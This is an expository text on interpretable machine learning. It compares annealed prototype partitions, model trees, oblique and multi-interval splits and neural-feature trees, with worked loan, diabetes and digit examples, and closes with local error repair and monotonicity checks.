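At a very high temperature, every case belongs equally to every prototype, so all the prototypes sit at the average of the whole dataset and act as one, however many there are. They separate only when the temperature is low enough.

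The smallest example has half the data at −1 and half at +1. Use squared distance and put two prototypes at −e and +e, where e is small. A case at +1 is at distance (1 − e)² from the right-hand prototype and (1 + e)² from the left-hand one, a difference of 4e. It therefore belongs to the right-hand prototype with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4e / T)), and a case at −1 belongs to it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4e / T)). These two probabilities add up to 1, so the new centroid is the first minus the second:

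new position = tanh(2e / T)

By symmetry, the other prototype moves to −tanh(2e / T). For positive e, tanh(2e / T) is less than 2e / T, so if T is 2 or more, each update moves both prototypes closer to 0, and repeated updates bring them back together. If T is below 2, a small gap grows. Starting from e = 0.1 at T = 1, the right-hand prototype moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96.

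| T | λ | Where the prototypes settle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | Both at 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Both at 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.66 | −0.38 and +0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.78 and +0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.96 and +0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Almost exactly −1 and +1 |

Mavridis and Baras derive the general condition. With squared distance, a prototype can divide once T falls below twice the variance of its cases along the direction in which they vary most. In the example the variance is 1, so the threshold is 2. Widely scattered groups therefore divide earlier than compact ones. This condition does not depend on an outcome such as default, whereas a greedy box tree chooses each split by how well it separates the outcomes.

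### Learning from one case at a time

The online version never stores the dataset. For each prototype it keeps two running averages and updates them whenever a case x arrives:

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + α(pᵢ − ρᵢ)

σᵢ ← σᵢ + α(x · pᵢ − σᵢ)

μᵢ = σᵢ / ρᵢ

The first average, ρᵢ, estimates the share of cases that belong to the prototype. The second also multiplies by each case's position, so dividing it by ρᵢ gives the centroid. The step size α shrinks as cases accumulate. In this version the algorithm also multiplies each exp(−dᵢ / T) by ρᵢ, which gives prototypes that already have many cases a larger share of each new one.

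Suppose two prototypes are at −0.5 and +0.5 with equal shares, T is 1, α is 0.1 and a new case is at +1. The case belongs to the right-hand prototype with probability 0.88. That prototype moves to 0.58, and the left-hand one moves in the same direction, to −0.46. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n after n cases, the prototypes converge with probability one to a locally stable arrangement, though not necessarily the best one. *Annealing Optimization for Progressive Learning with Stochastic Approximation* (2022), a companion paper, reports that the online version takes more steps than the stored-data version, but each step is much faster and it often needs fewer observations.

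Once the prototypes settle, the algorithm lowers the temperature λ by a fixed factor and replaces each prototype with two placed slightly apart. If the temperature is too high for a split, the two drift back together and the algorithm discards one. Otherwise they separate and it keeps both. The number of prototypes can at most double at each temperature. The algorithm also removes any prototype whose share of the cases is close to zero.

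The local models learn from the same stream. When a case arrives, the algorithm adjusts the local model of the cell it falls in, using a step size β that shrinks more slowly than the prototypes' step size α. For example, if β = 1/n^(2/3) and α = 1/n, then β is ten times as large as α after 1,000 cases. The cells then move slowly enough that each local model can be trained as if its cell were fixed. If the local models are constants, they don't need a separate step size, because a running average of the outcomes is enough.

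Mavridis and Baras acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The prototypes follow the spread of the inputs, but the best partition for prediction would depend on how well the local models fit. A region where the function is flat may therefore receive as many cells as one where it bends sharply. For classification, they offer a variant that uses the outcomes, in which each prototype has a class and only cases of that class move it. In the loan example, "default" prototypes would settle among people who defaulted and "repay" prototypes among people who repaid.

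### Dividing cells to form a tree

The worst-case training time for a single layer of K prototypes increases with K², so the tree breaks the work into smaller problems. The analyst sets a rule for when a layer is finished: λ has reached a minimum, the number of prototypes has reached a maximum, or the latest cooling step has improved the result too little. The algorithm then fixes the partition and anneals separately inside each cell. A new case goes to the nearest prototype in the top layer, then to the nearest one inside that cell, and so on down to a leaf, where it updates only that leaf's prototypes. Cells can have different numbers of children.

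In classification, the algorithm also checks whether all the prototypes in a finished partition have the same class. If they do, it replaces them with one and stops dividing that cell. In a two-dimensional test, this greatly reduced the number of prototypes and left most of them near the boundary between the classes.

According to Mavridis and Baras, giving every cell k children reduces the computation from order K² to order k² + log_k K, where K is the number of final cells. With 64 final cells and four children per cell, those expressions equal 4,096 and 19, but they omit constants and should not be read as running times. The paper's fuller worst-case formula for the same tree includes 21 small annealing problems (one at the root, four below it and 16 below those), each using a quarter of the observations, and implies about 63 times less computation. A prediction requires 12 distance calculations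 instead of 64.

The tree doesn't always assign an input to the closest prototype in the final layer. Suppose the top layer has prototypes at 0 and 10, so the border is at 5. The left cell contains prototypes at −2 and 2, and the right cell contains prototypes at 7 and 13. An input at 4.8 goes left and is assigned to the prototype at 2, although the one at 7 is closer. A correct explanation of that prediction has to include the comparison at each layer, not just the final prototype.

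### Coarse features near the root

Each layer can use a different description of the data, starting with a rough version of each case at the top and adding detail further down. A lender could divide applicants by debt ratio alone in the first layer and add the payment record in the second. For images and sounds, Mavridis and Baras suggest wavelets, which are filters that represent a signal at several levels of detail. Most of the early comparisons then take little computation, and the algorithm examines fine detail only within a small part of the space.

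*Towards the One Learning Algorithm Hypothesis* (Mavridis and Baras, 2021) contains the most realistic test of this idea, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first layer used ten prototypes and 7 × 7 pixel versions of the images, and it classified 82 per cent of the test images correctly. A second layer, using 14 × 14 pixels, brought the total to 212 prototypes and the accuracy to 89 per cent. Two further layers used the outputs of fixed filters that tolerate small shifts and distortions, bringing the total to 1,960 prototypes and the accuracy to 97.21 per cent on 10,000 test images. Neural networks had passed 99 per cent on these digits in the 1990s.

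Mavridis and Baras print prototypes from the first two layers, which readers can view as small pictures of digits. The deeper prototypes are harder to picture because they consist of filter outputs instead of pixels. In this test, the easily viewed part of the model is 89 per cent accurate, and the rest of the accuracy comes from the deeper layers.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The share of all cases that fall in a cell, divided by the cell's volume, estimates how densely cases occur at any point in that cell. In their main theoretical result, Mavridis and Baras prove that this estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true density as the number of cases goes to infinity, if the temperature goes to zero and the number of cells goes to infinity more slowly than the number of cases. A tree of fixed depth is enough, because a cell can have any number of children. If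 the layers use different features, the last one must use the full data. Under similar conditions, the classification variant approaches the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with the same features. The simpler rule of copying the nearest prototype's class has at most twice that error.

Every version of the theorem requires an unlimited number of cells, so it guarantees nothing for a tree with eight leaves or even 1,960, and nobody could read a model with unlimited cells. The proof also assumes that the prototypes are optimally placed, while the result for the online update guarantees only a locally stable arrangement.

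### A typical case or a list of conditions

A box explains a prediction with a short list of conditions, such as "debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment", while a nearest-prototype cell explains it with the typical case that the applicant most resembles. People often reason from examples, and for a handwritten digit, a picture of a typical 7 is far more useful than thresholds on individual pixels. Prototypes also handle slanted boundaries better than boxes, because two prototypes are enough to produce a diagonal border.

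The drawback is that resemblance depends on the measure used. Suppose the lender places three prototypes by hand and uses squared distance, recording a missed payment as 1 and none as 0.

| Prototype | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | Repay |
| Q | 0.6 | 0 | Default |
| R | 0.2 | 1 | Default |

These prototypes make the same prediction as the loan tree for almost everyone. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and a missed payment is at distance 0.09 from R and 1.01 from Q, so the typical case is R, someone with low debt who has missed a payment. If the lender records debt as a percentage, 0.5 becomes 50 and the distances become 900 from R and 101 from Q. The typical case is now Q, someone with high debt and a clean record. The prediction is still "default", but changing the unit has changed the explanation. In the loan tree, the test "debt ratio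 above 0.4" would become "above 40 per cent", which means the same thing.

A distance also involves every feature, while the path to a box involves only the few that the tree tested. With 50 features, the reader would have to weigh 50 differences to see why one prototype was closer than another. A centroid also may not resemble any real case. Of the 400 people in cell A, 100 have missed a payment, so the centroid has a payment record of 0.25, which no applicant can have. The lender could show a real applicant close to the centroid instead, but the model would still measure distances to the centroid.

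### Whether localisation makes the model explainable

In their 2022 paper, Mavridis and Baras briefly argue that localisation makes the method explainable because it lets people understand the input space. Cells shrink quickly from layer to layer, which allows simple local models. A designer can also find the cell with the highest error rate and divide only that one. In their earlier paper on digits, Mavridis and Baras describe two senses in which the model is interpretable. People can look at the prototypes if the data can be visualised, and can otherwise still use the cells to see where errors are concentrated. Mavridis and Baras say this lets people understand when and why the model fails.

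Cells show where a model fails. In the loan tree, 150 of the 205 errors are in cell A, and a prototype partition with the same cells would show the same thing. But we can't tell from the error count why the model fails there. The people in A who repaid may have had savings that the lender never recorded, or some of the records may be wrong. Box trees locate errors just as well, so this is an advantage over neural networks but not over the trees in the previous section.

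The online algorithm first trains the cells that receive the most cases, which aren't necessarily those with the highest error rates. Mavridis and Baras note that searching the whole tree for the highest error rate takes a lot of computation. Among the loan applicants, the algorithm would start with cell C, which has 500 people and only 25 errors. Changes are also less contained than in a box tree. Replacing the constant in one cell affects only that cell, but moving a prototype shifts its border with every neighbour under the same parent.

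The experiments in the 2022 paper don't test explainability. They use clustering and classification problems with data drawn from two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and functions of one or two variables. They show that the number of prototypes grows as the temperature falls, and that the tree trains much faster than a single layer. Anyone can see two-dimensional cells on a plot, but that is little evidence that people could understand the cells in data with 50 features. Neither this paper nor the one on digits includes a study in which people predicted the model's output, looked for a mistake or used the model to make a decision. The 2022 paper's passage on explainability cites a survey of explainable reinforcement learning, which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, but reports no evidence of its own.

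### Systems that switch between linear rules

The method has since found a more natural use in control engineering, where many systems follow one simple rule under some conditions and a different one under others. The cells then correspond to real regimes of the system, and each local model estimates the rule for one regime.

Mavridis and Johansson tested this on two simulated systems. In one, the output is x + 2 when x is between −4 and −1, −x between −1 and 2, and x + 2 again above 2. The algorithm passed repeatedly over 150 noisy observations and produced five prototypes. It correctly identified two rules, because the cells at both ends had the same local model. It assigned one observation near a border to the wrong rule. A lower final temperature would have avoided that error but required more prototypes. The other system resembled a vehicle that does not respond to very light pressure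 on the pedal. The algorithm found its two regimes with four prototypes, using three simulated seconds of data, or 300 observations.

Mavridis and Johansson say that when to stop adding prototypes remains an open question. Flat-sided cells also can't reproduce a curved border exactly, so predictions may jump in the wrong place. One remedy is to blend the local models according to the soft assignment probabilities. This makes the output smoother but gives up localisation, because every local model then contributes to every prediction. In *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations*, Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues (2025) learn curved borders with a polynomial classifier instead of fixing flat-sided regions in advance.

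Mavridis, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) moved from simulations to measurements from a real 5G network in *Learning a Network Digital Twin as a Hybrid System*. A robot drove around an outdoor area served by two base stations and recorded signal strength and quality. After about 20 seconds and 500 observations, the algorithm had produced 38 prototypes, each with a constant local model. It reached a low error sooner than a neural network with 100 neurons and adapted faster when the 5G network changed.

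The researchers then simulated a fault by setting the signal quality for one base station to zero for about six seconds. Because the model recorded which cells belonged to that station, it could cancel their values during the fault and restore them afterwards without retraining. The neural network had to relearn after each change. This is good evidence that localisation makes a model easier to repair, although it comes from one site and a comparison with one small network. Mavridis and colleagues also call the model explainable, but they measured prediction error and speed of adaptation, not whether an engineer could understand the 38 cells.

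## How many cells a problem needs and what each contains

The number of cells a tree needs depends on what each cell can contain. Suppose a tree must predict |x|, the distance of x from 0, to within 0.05 for every x between −1 and 1. A cell that predicts a constant can only cover inputs whose true values differ by at most 0.1, so a tree that splits at 0 and then cuts each side into equal pieces needs 20 cells, ten on each side. Merging the two cells next to 0 saves one. For a tolerance of 0.005, the same tree design needs 200 cells. If each cell can contain a straight line, two cells are enough for any tolerance, because |x| equals −x below 0 and x above it.

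The loan data allow a similar exchange. A tree with four leaves could give the default rate for each combination of debt and payment record. Two leaves can give the same four rates if each holds a short formula, in which "missed" is 1 for people who have missed a payment and 0 for everyone else:

- Debt ratio above 0.4: default rate = 0.60 + 0.10 × missed
- Debt ratio at most 0.4: default rate = 0.05 + 0.65 × missed

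Both trees contain four rates' worth of numbers. The second has half as many cells, but each takes longer to read.

### Choosing splits for cells that hold formulas

A tree with formulas in its leaves is called a model tree. An early program for growing them was M5, which Quinlan (1992) introduced in *Learning with Continuous Classes*. M5 begins as if its leaves were going to hold constants. It scores a split by how much it reduces the standard deviation (sd), which measures how widely the outcomes are spread:

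score = sd(all cases) − Σᵢ (share of cases in part i) × sd(part i)

The algorithm fits a linear formula at each node only after it has grown the tree. Working up from the bottom, it then replaces a branch with a single formula wherever that lowers the estimated error. To avoid favouring long formulas, it multiplies the average training error by (n + v) / (n − v), where n is the number of cases and v the number of parameters. For a formula with five parameters, this factor is 1.67 with 20 cases and 1.05 with 200.

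Quinlan tested M5 on artificial data in which a binary feature determined which of two linear formulas produced the outcome. M5 grew a tree with two leaves, whereas CART had grown 13 on data of this kind. The variance of M5's errors was 9.5 per cent of the variance of the outcomes, compared with 17 per cent for CART. The right split was easy to find because the average outcomes under the two formulas were 3 and −3.

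M5's score fails on |x|. If the inputs are evenly spread, the outcomes on each side of 0 vary exactly as much as the outcomes overall, so a split at 0 scores zero. The best-scoring split is near 0.63 or −0.63, which cuts off the end of one arm and leaves the bend inside the larger cell. Czajkowski and Kretowski (2024) give another example, where the outcome is 0 for x between −4 and −2 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 2. A split at −2 with a line on each side would fit perfectly, but CART splits at −0.44 and M5 at −1.18. Wang, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *CLARITree*, describe the general problem as a mismatch between how M5 scores splits and the formulas it finally uses.

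The obvious remedy is to fit a formula on both sides of every candidate split and compare the errors. Kim, Loh and colleagues (2007), in *Visualizable and interpretable regression models with good prediction power*, calculate that choosing one split this way requires 2K(M − 1) regressions for K numerical features that each take M values. With 20 features and 1,000 values each, that is 39,960 regressions.

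GUIDE, which Loh (2002) introduced in *Regression Trees with Unbiased Variable Selection and Interaction Detection*, avoids most of this work by choosing the feature before the threshold. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, it fits one formula to all the cases in a cell and notes whether each prediction was too low or too high. For each numerical feature, it then sorts the cases into four groups by value and tests whether the low and high predictions are unevenly distributed among the groups. On |x|, the best single line is flat at 0.5. Its predictions are too low in the two outer quarters of the range and too high in the two inner ones, so the test detects the pattern. GUIDE then fits a line on each side of every possible threshold and picks 0 as the threshold.

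Choosing the feature separately also removes the bias towards features that allow more splits, which tends to arise when a program tries every split on every feature. In data on 263 baseball players' salaries, CART and M5 both split first on career times at bat, which allowed 256 splits. Neither split on years in the major leagues, which allowed only 20, although human analysts had found experience important. CART also split on the player's team, which allowed over two million ways to divide 22 teams into two groups. Kim and colleagues think selection bias is the likely explanation. *Regression by Parts* warns that conclusions drawn from the cells may be wrong if the choice of splits is biased.

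In model-based partitioning, which Zeileis and Hothorn describe in *Parties, Models, Mobsters*, the analyst chooses which features go in the formula and which may define cells. The program fits the formula and tests whether its coefficients stay stable as each of the other features changes. It splits on the feature with the strongest instability and stops when none is significant.

When the outcome is a category, such as "default" or "repay", each leaf can hold a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of each category. In *Logistic Model Trees*, Landwehr, Hall and Frank (2004) build each leaf's formula by refining the one above it, so the formula for a small cell also draws on cases from the larger cells that contain it. On 36 datasets, their trees were more accurate than C4.5, CART and plain logistic regression, and competitive with boosted trees, which combine the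 predictions of many trees.

CLARITree applies SPLIT's lookahead to model trees, so its greedy completions have linear formulas in the leaves. As each case crosses the threshold, it updates the previous calculation, which takes on the order of k² steps for k features, while refitting each formula from scratch would take on the order of k³. On one artificial dataset, its mean squared error on new cases was 4.03, compared with 15.41 for a greedy tree. Wang and colleagues penalise each leaf, but their penalty on the formulas shrinks the coefficients without removing any, so with 50 features, the formulas in an eight-leaf tree could contain 408 numbers.

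### What a coefficient in a cell means

A coefficient in a leaf describes only the cases in that leaf. In the two-leaf loan tree, a missed payment is associated with a default rate 10 percentage points higher among borrowers with high debt and 65 points higher among those with low debt. A single least-squares formula with no split or interaction term would estimate a 39-point difference for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. Loh recommends leaving interaction terms out of the leaf formulas so that readers see interactions as differences between leaves.

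Zeileis and Hothorn give a medical example with data on diabetes in 768 Pima women. They chose blood glucose for the formula and let the program use seven other features to define the cells, which produced three cells. The table converts each cell's coefficients into odds (the chance of having diabetes divided by the chance of not having it) and predicted risks.

| Group | Women | Odds multiply by, per 10 points of glucose | Risk at glucose 120 | Risk at glucose 130 |
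|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index at most 26.3 | 167 | 1.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Index above 26.3, aged 30 or under | 304 | 1.6 | 25% | 35% |
| Index above 26.3, over 30 | 297 | 1.3 | 51% | 57% |

The thinnest women have the largest coefficient, but their risk rises by only four points between these two readings, while the risk of the younger, heavier women rises by ten. A reader who compared only the coefficients could easily misjudge in which group glucose makes the most difference.

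Coefficients get harder to read when several features share a formula, because each describes what its feature adds after the formula has accounted for the others. Kim and colleagues give the example of a well-known regression for house prices around Boston, where the coefficient for distance from employment centres was negative even though prices tended to be higher further away. M5's tree for the baseball salaries had five leaves with long formulas, and in one leaf, hits in 1986 had a positive coefficient and career hits a negative one. Kim and colleagues call this tree five times as hard to interpret as an ordinary regression. They prefer to allow only one or two features per leaf, so that a reader can look at a graph and ignore the coefficients. Their tree for the same players with one feature per leaf has three leaves, and it predicts salary from career runs for players with up to three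 years' experience, from career hits for those with four to six, and from the previous season's hits for those with more.

### Jumps at the borders

The formulas in neighbouring cells don't have to agree where the cells meet. In the diabetes tree, a woman with a body mass index of 28 and a glucose reading of 120 has a predicted risk of 25 per cent at age 30 and 51 per cent at 31. Risk may well rise with age, but it is very unlikely to double in a year. The jump occurs because the tree needs a threshold somewhere, and readers shouldn't take it as a fact about women turning 31.

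M5 reduces such jumps by mixing the leaf's prediction with those of the formulas above it. At each step up the tree, the new prediction is

(n × prediction from below + 15 × prediction of this node's formula) / (n + 15)

where n is the number of training cases in the branch below. If a leaf with 45 cases predicts 10 and the formula above it predicts 14, the result is 11. In leaves with about 300 cases, like the two in the example, the formula above would have a weight of less than 5 per cent, so most of the jump would remain. Smoothing lowered the error on three of Quinlan's four tasks and raised it slightly on the artificial one. It also makes a prediction harder to trace, because the reader has to combine every formula on the path.

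A more thorough remedy is a soft tree, which sends each case down both branches with different weights. Like blending the local models of prototype cells, this removes the jumps but gives up localisation. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider a soft tree a black box because it loses localisation (*Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*).

Linear leaves can also predict values outside the range of the training outcomes, which constant leaves can't. Quinlan left open whether this was an advantage. Kim and colleagues prevent it by cutting off each leaf's predictions at the lowest and highest outcomes among its training cases.

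### Twenty-seven methods on 52 datasets

In 2007, Kim and colleagues compared 27 methods on 52 datasets, each with 96 to 21,252 training cases. They divided each method's typical error size on new cases by that of ordinary linear regression, so lower numbers are better. Several versions of GUIDE differed mainly in what their leaves could contain, so comparing them shows the trade-off between the number of leaves and the complexity of the formulas in them.

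| Program and local model | Average leaves | Error relative to linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| CART, constant | 55 | 0.97 |
| GUIDE, constant | 20 | 1.0 |
| GUIDE, line in one feature | 10.3 | 0.96 |
| GUIDE, curve in one feature | 6.7 | 0.98 |
| GUIDE, formula in two features | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| GUIDE, formula in many features | 3.7 | 0.86 |

The lowest error, 0.78, came from a committee of rule-based models. Thirteen methods, including the two-feature trees, did not differ significantly from it. Kim and colleagues conclude that only their two-feature trees belonged to this leading group and were also easy to read and draw. Their point about readability is fair, but "not significantly different" doesn't mean equally accurate. The two-feature trees' squared error averaged about 80 per cent of linear regression's, and the best method's about 60 per cent. The comparison is also dated, because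 its neural network had three hidden units, far fewer than modern networks have.

### Slanted boundaries

Formulas in the leaves help when the outcome changes gradually, but a boundary between classes can also run at an angle to the features. Suppose the task is to separate points above the diagonal of a unit square from points below it. A tree that splits on one feature at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It can cut the square into K columns and split each one at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. In every column, this misclassifies two small triangles, each with an area of 1/(8K²). The total error is therefore

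K × 2 × 1/(8K²) = 1/(4K)

Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes 25 columns and 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 500 leaves. A single slanted split, "y − x above 0", needs two leaves and makes no errors.

Sheh and Monteath (2026) use the same boundary in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* to argue that a tree can be traceable without being usefully explainable. They say a person learns no more from the staircase's many rules than from the weights of a neural network. This goes a little too far, since each rule still correctly describes what the tree does in its box. But a reader might go through 50 such rules without ever noticing that they all follow from comparing y with x.

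Sometimes the analyst can replace a slanted boundary with a single threshold by choosing a better feature. In the loan example, "debt ratio above 0.4" means that debt payments exceed 0.4 times income. The boundary of that region is a slanted line on a plot of payments against income. If the lender had recorded only the two amounts, an ordinary tree would have needed a staircase of splits to approximate the line.

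Other programs learn slanted splits, usually called oblique splits, from the data. Such a split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ b

Each oblique test takes more effort to read. With 50 features, a path with three oblique tests can involve 150 weights, and it's hard to tell which applicants fall on which side of each test. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, point out that limiting each split to two features lets a reader draw the boundary. Finding the best oblique split is also NP-hard, so programs rely on approximate searches.

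*Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* (Good, Kovach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alternates between learning weighted sums of features and growing a new tree on them. On a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements, an ordinary tree averaged 13 splits and 93.5 per cent accuracy, while the method's trees averaged 1.3 splits and 97.2 per cent. Plain logistic regression reached 97.4 per cent, so nearly all the tree's success on this dataset came from a single good weighted sum. On handwritten digits, the number of splits fell only from about 320 to between 240 and 260, which is still far too many to read.

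### Several intervals in one test

Another way to shrink a tree is to let one test use several thresholds on the same feature. In Upadhya and Cohen's trees, a test might send debt ratios below 0.1 and above 0.6 to the left and everything in between to the right. The program first grows a small tree on one feature to divide its values into intervals. It then assigns the intervals to branches, moving one at a time to make the branches as pure as possible. On |x|, such a test could put matching intervals on both sides of 0 in the same cell, so ten constants would be enough instead of 19.

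Upadhya and Cohen tested the method on 26 datasets. At a depth of six, their two-way trees averaged 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.1 for CART. Trees with up to three branches at each test averaged 87.8 per cent. Comparing trees of equal depth favours the three-way trees, because at depth six they can have 729 leaves and two-way trees only 64. At a depth of four, where three-way trees can have at most 81 leaves, they averaged 85.9 per cent, 0.8 points more than CART at depth six.

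The gain comes partly from making the tests more complex. In the tree that Upadhya and Cohen show for an eye-movement dataset, three of the tests would each need at least three more splits in an ordinary tree. They acknowledge that their tests can be harder to understand than a single threshold and that nobody has yet studied how well people read them.

### Many features

A grid that divides each of d features into ten intervals has 10^d cells, which is 100 for two features and a million for six. A million cases would average 10,000 per cell with two features and one per cell with six. With ten features, at most one cell in 10,000 would contain any data. This problem is known as the curse of dimensionality.

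The same difficulty affects theorems showing that trees eventually find the right answer. Kim and colleagues prove that predictions from their two-feature trees converge to the true function as the number of cases grows. Among other conditions, the widest cell must shrink to a point, while the number of cases in even the emptiest cell must grow faster than the logarithm of the total number of cases. Halving the width of every cell along each of 50 dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

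Trees can avoid this if only a few features matter. If the outcome depends on two features out of 50, a tree can use 100 cells and ignore the other 48. Quinlan's data on drug activity had 563 cases and 128 features, so even a grid with two intervals per feature would have had 2¹²⁸ cells. M5's trees averaged 9.6 leaves, and their error variance was 21 per cent of the outcome variance, against 39 per cent for linear regression. A greedy search may still miss the relevant features if, as with XOR, they are informative only in combination.

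Adaptive splitting doesn't help when many features matter everywhere. Suppose a risk score adds one point for each of ten warning signs. An exact tree with a constant in each cell has to test all ten signs on every path, so it needs 1,024 cells. With a linear formula, it needs only one. But if the outcome depends on whether the number of warning signs is odd or even, using linear formulas only halves the number of cells, to 512, because each cell can leave only one sign untested. With 20 signs, the tree would need more than half a million.

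### Trees on top of learned features

Pixels and words make poor split variables. A single pixel carries little information about what an image shows, and its value can change completely when the object moves slightly. If a word appears in only 1 per cent of documents, splitting on it leaves the other 99 per cent together. A word's meaning also depends on its neighbours, and other documents may use different words for the same idea. A tree that splits on pixels or words therefore needs many tests to capture something a person would describe in one phrase.

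One solution is to let a neural network find better features and use them as the inputs to a tree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán start with a trained convolutional network, which detects patterns in small areas of an image and combines them layer by layer. They keep the convolutional layers, which turn each image into a list of neuron outputs, and replace the later layers, which turn those outputs into a class, with a tree that has sparse oblique splits. They fit the tree to the original network's answer for each image.

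Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán train their trees with Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts with a fixed tree structure and repeatedly adjusts the splits and leaves. Because nodes in separate branches handle different inputs, the method can improve them independently. A penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a node whose weights all reach zero drops out of the tree. This tends to leave the root with far more nonzero weights than the nodes near the leaves, so they add a setting that distributes the weights differently.

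The resulting trees often have just one leaf per class, and their answers closely match those of the layers they replace. A reader can follow an image's path through the tree and list the neurons that the tests use. Relatively few neurons separate any pair of classes. In a collection of clothing images, one neuron helps tell shoes from bags by responding to an area at the front of the shoe, where shoe pictures are empty but bag pictures show a corner of the bag. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used such knowledge to edit a misclassified image so that the network classified it correctly.

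The convolutional layers remain as opaque as before. A map can show where in the image a neuron responds, but people still have to work out what it detects, and the neuron may respond to something else in other images. The tree's path is part of the real decision only if the tree replaces the later layers. If the original network stays in use, the tree is a surrogate for those layers.

Designers can make the tests easier to read by training a network to recognise named concepts, such as "striped" or "has wings", and letting the tree split on those. A language model can also answer a question at each node, for example whether a loan applicant's letter mentions losing a job. Either way, anyone can read the path, but a black box determines which branch is taken. If each answer were correct 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all the answers on a four-question path would be correct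 only 81 per cent of the time. To check a prediction, the lender would have to read the letter as well as the path.

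## Finding and fixing errors cell by cell

A lender who wants to improve the three-cell loan tree can start with cell A, which covers people with a debt ratio above 0.4 and contains 150 of the 205 errors. The lender might reread the cell's 400 files, notice that many of the people who repaid had good incomes, and add income to the records.

### Splitting the worst cell

The lender splits A at an income of 50,000 a year and leaves the rest of the tree alone.

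| Cell | Who is in it | People | Defaults | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Debt ratio above 0.4, income below 50,000 | 250 | 220 | Default | 30 |
| A2 | Debt ratio above 0.4, income at least 50,000 | 150 | 30 | Repay | 30 |
| B | Debt ratio at most 0.4, missed payment | 100 | 70 | Default | 30 |
| C | Debt ratio at most 0.4, no missed payment | 500 | 25 | Repay | 25 |

The extra leaf cuts errors among the people in A from 150 to 60, and total errors from 205 to 115. It prevents 90 errors in 1,000 records, so it is worth adding at any penalty per leaf below 0.09. No prediction in B or C changes. If the lender had instead rerun the learning program on all 1,000 records, the program might have chosen a different first split, which could have changed anyone's prediction. Annealed partitions also refine one cell at a time, as new cases arrive.

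Analysts can make local repairs to a black box too. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) describes an earlier method called patching, which looks for regions where a classifier tends to be wrong and trains a second model to make predictions there, keeping the original predictions elsewhere. But the analyst needs a separate search to find the regions, and the original model is no easier to interpret afterwards.

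### Checking a rule for every possible applicant

A model can also break a rule it should follow, even if no case in the records shows the violation. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation in credit scoring imposes monotonicity, which means a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. In the loan tree, if an applicant's debt ratio rises and nothing else changes, the prediction must never switch from "default" to "repay".

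We can check whether the tree obeys this rule by comparing its cells. The tree breaks the rule if raising the debt ratio, with income and payment record unchanged, can move an applicant from a "default" cell to a "repay" cell. It has two cells of each kind, so there are four pairs to compare. Checking the applicants' records wouldn't be enough, because few applicants differ only in their debt ratio.

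| From | To | Can a higher debt ratio alone move someone across? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | No, the incomes differ |
| A1 | C | No, C has lower debt ratios |
| B | C | No, the payment records differ |
| B | A2 | Yes, for people with a missed payment and an income of at least 50,000 |

An applicant with a missed payment and an income of 60,000 therefore gets "default" at a debt ratio of 0.3 and "repay" at 0.5. This applicant could turn a refusal into an approval by taking on more debt. Because the cells cover the whole input space, the table also proves that the tree doesn't violate this rule anywhere else. A tree with 50 cells of each kind would need 2,500 comparisons, which is easy for a computer but too many for most readers.

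The original three-cell tree did not have this flaw, because it predicted default for everyone with high debt. The lender introduced the flaw by splitting A. A local repair does not change the predictions in other cells, but it can break a rule about how the predictions in different cells relate, so the lender has to check such rules again after every change.

The flaw has two obvious fixes. Suppose 20 of the people in B have incomes of at least 50,000 and 12 of them defaulted, while 30 of the people in A2 have missed a payment and 8 of them defaulted. The lender could predict "repay" for the 20 people in B, which would raise the total errors from 115 to 119. Everyone with a high income would then get "repay", so the lender could redraw the tree with four leaves by testing income first. Alternatively, the lender could predict "default" for the 30 people in A2, which would raise the total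 to 129. With this second fix, the lender would make more errors but approve fewer people who go on to default. It is cheaper than the first if an unpaid loan costs the lender more than one and a half times as much as turning away a good customer.

Researchers have automated such repairs. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) lists a method that adjusts the probabilities in a tree's leaves wherever they violate monotonicity. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) presents a program that extracts the box for each path and repairs the boxes until the predictions meet a requirement for fairness between groups. But no program can determine from the tree alone whether a violation is an accident. If the lender used to approve high-debt applicants with missed payments only when a manager vouched for them, those in the records would be unusually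 reliable, and the odd prediction would reflect that history.

### How far to trust a cell's error rate

Cell B has an error rate of 30 per cent, but that figure comes from only 100 people. For an error rate p measured on n people, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For B this gives 30 per cent plus or minus 9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 per cent. For C, with 500 people, the margin is 2 points. Among the 20 people in B with high incomes, the default rate is 60 per cent plus or minus 21 points. We therefore can't tell from the records whether "default" or "repay" is the better prediction for that group, and the choice between the two repairs depends partly on this. Each time a split halves the number of people in a cell, the margin grows by about 40 per cent.

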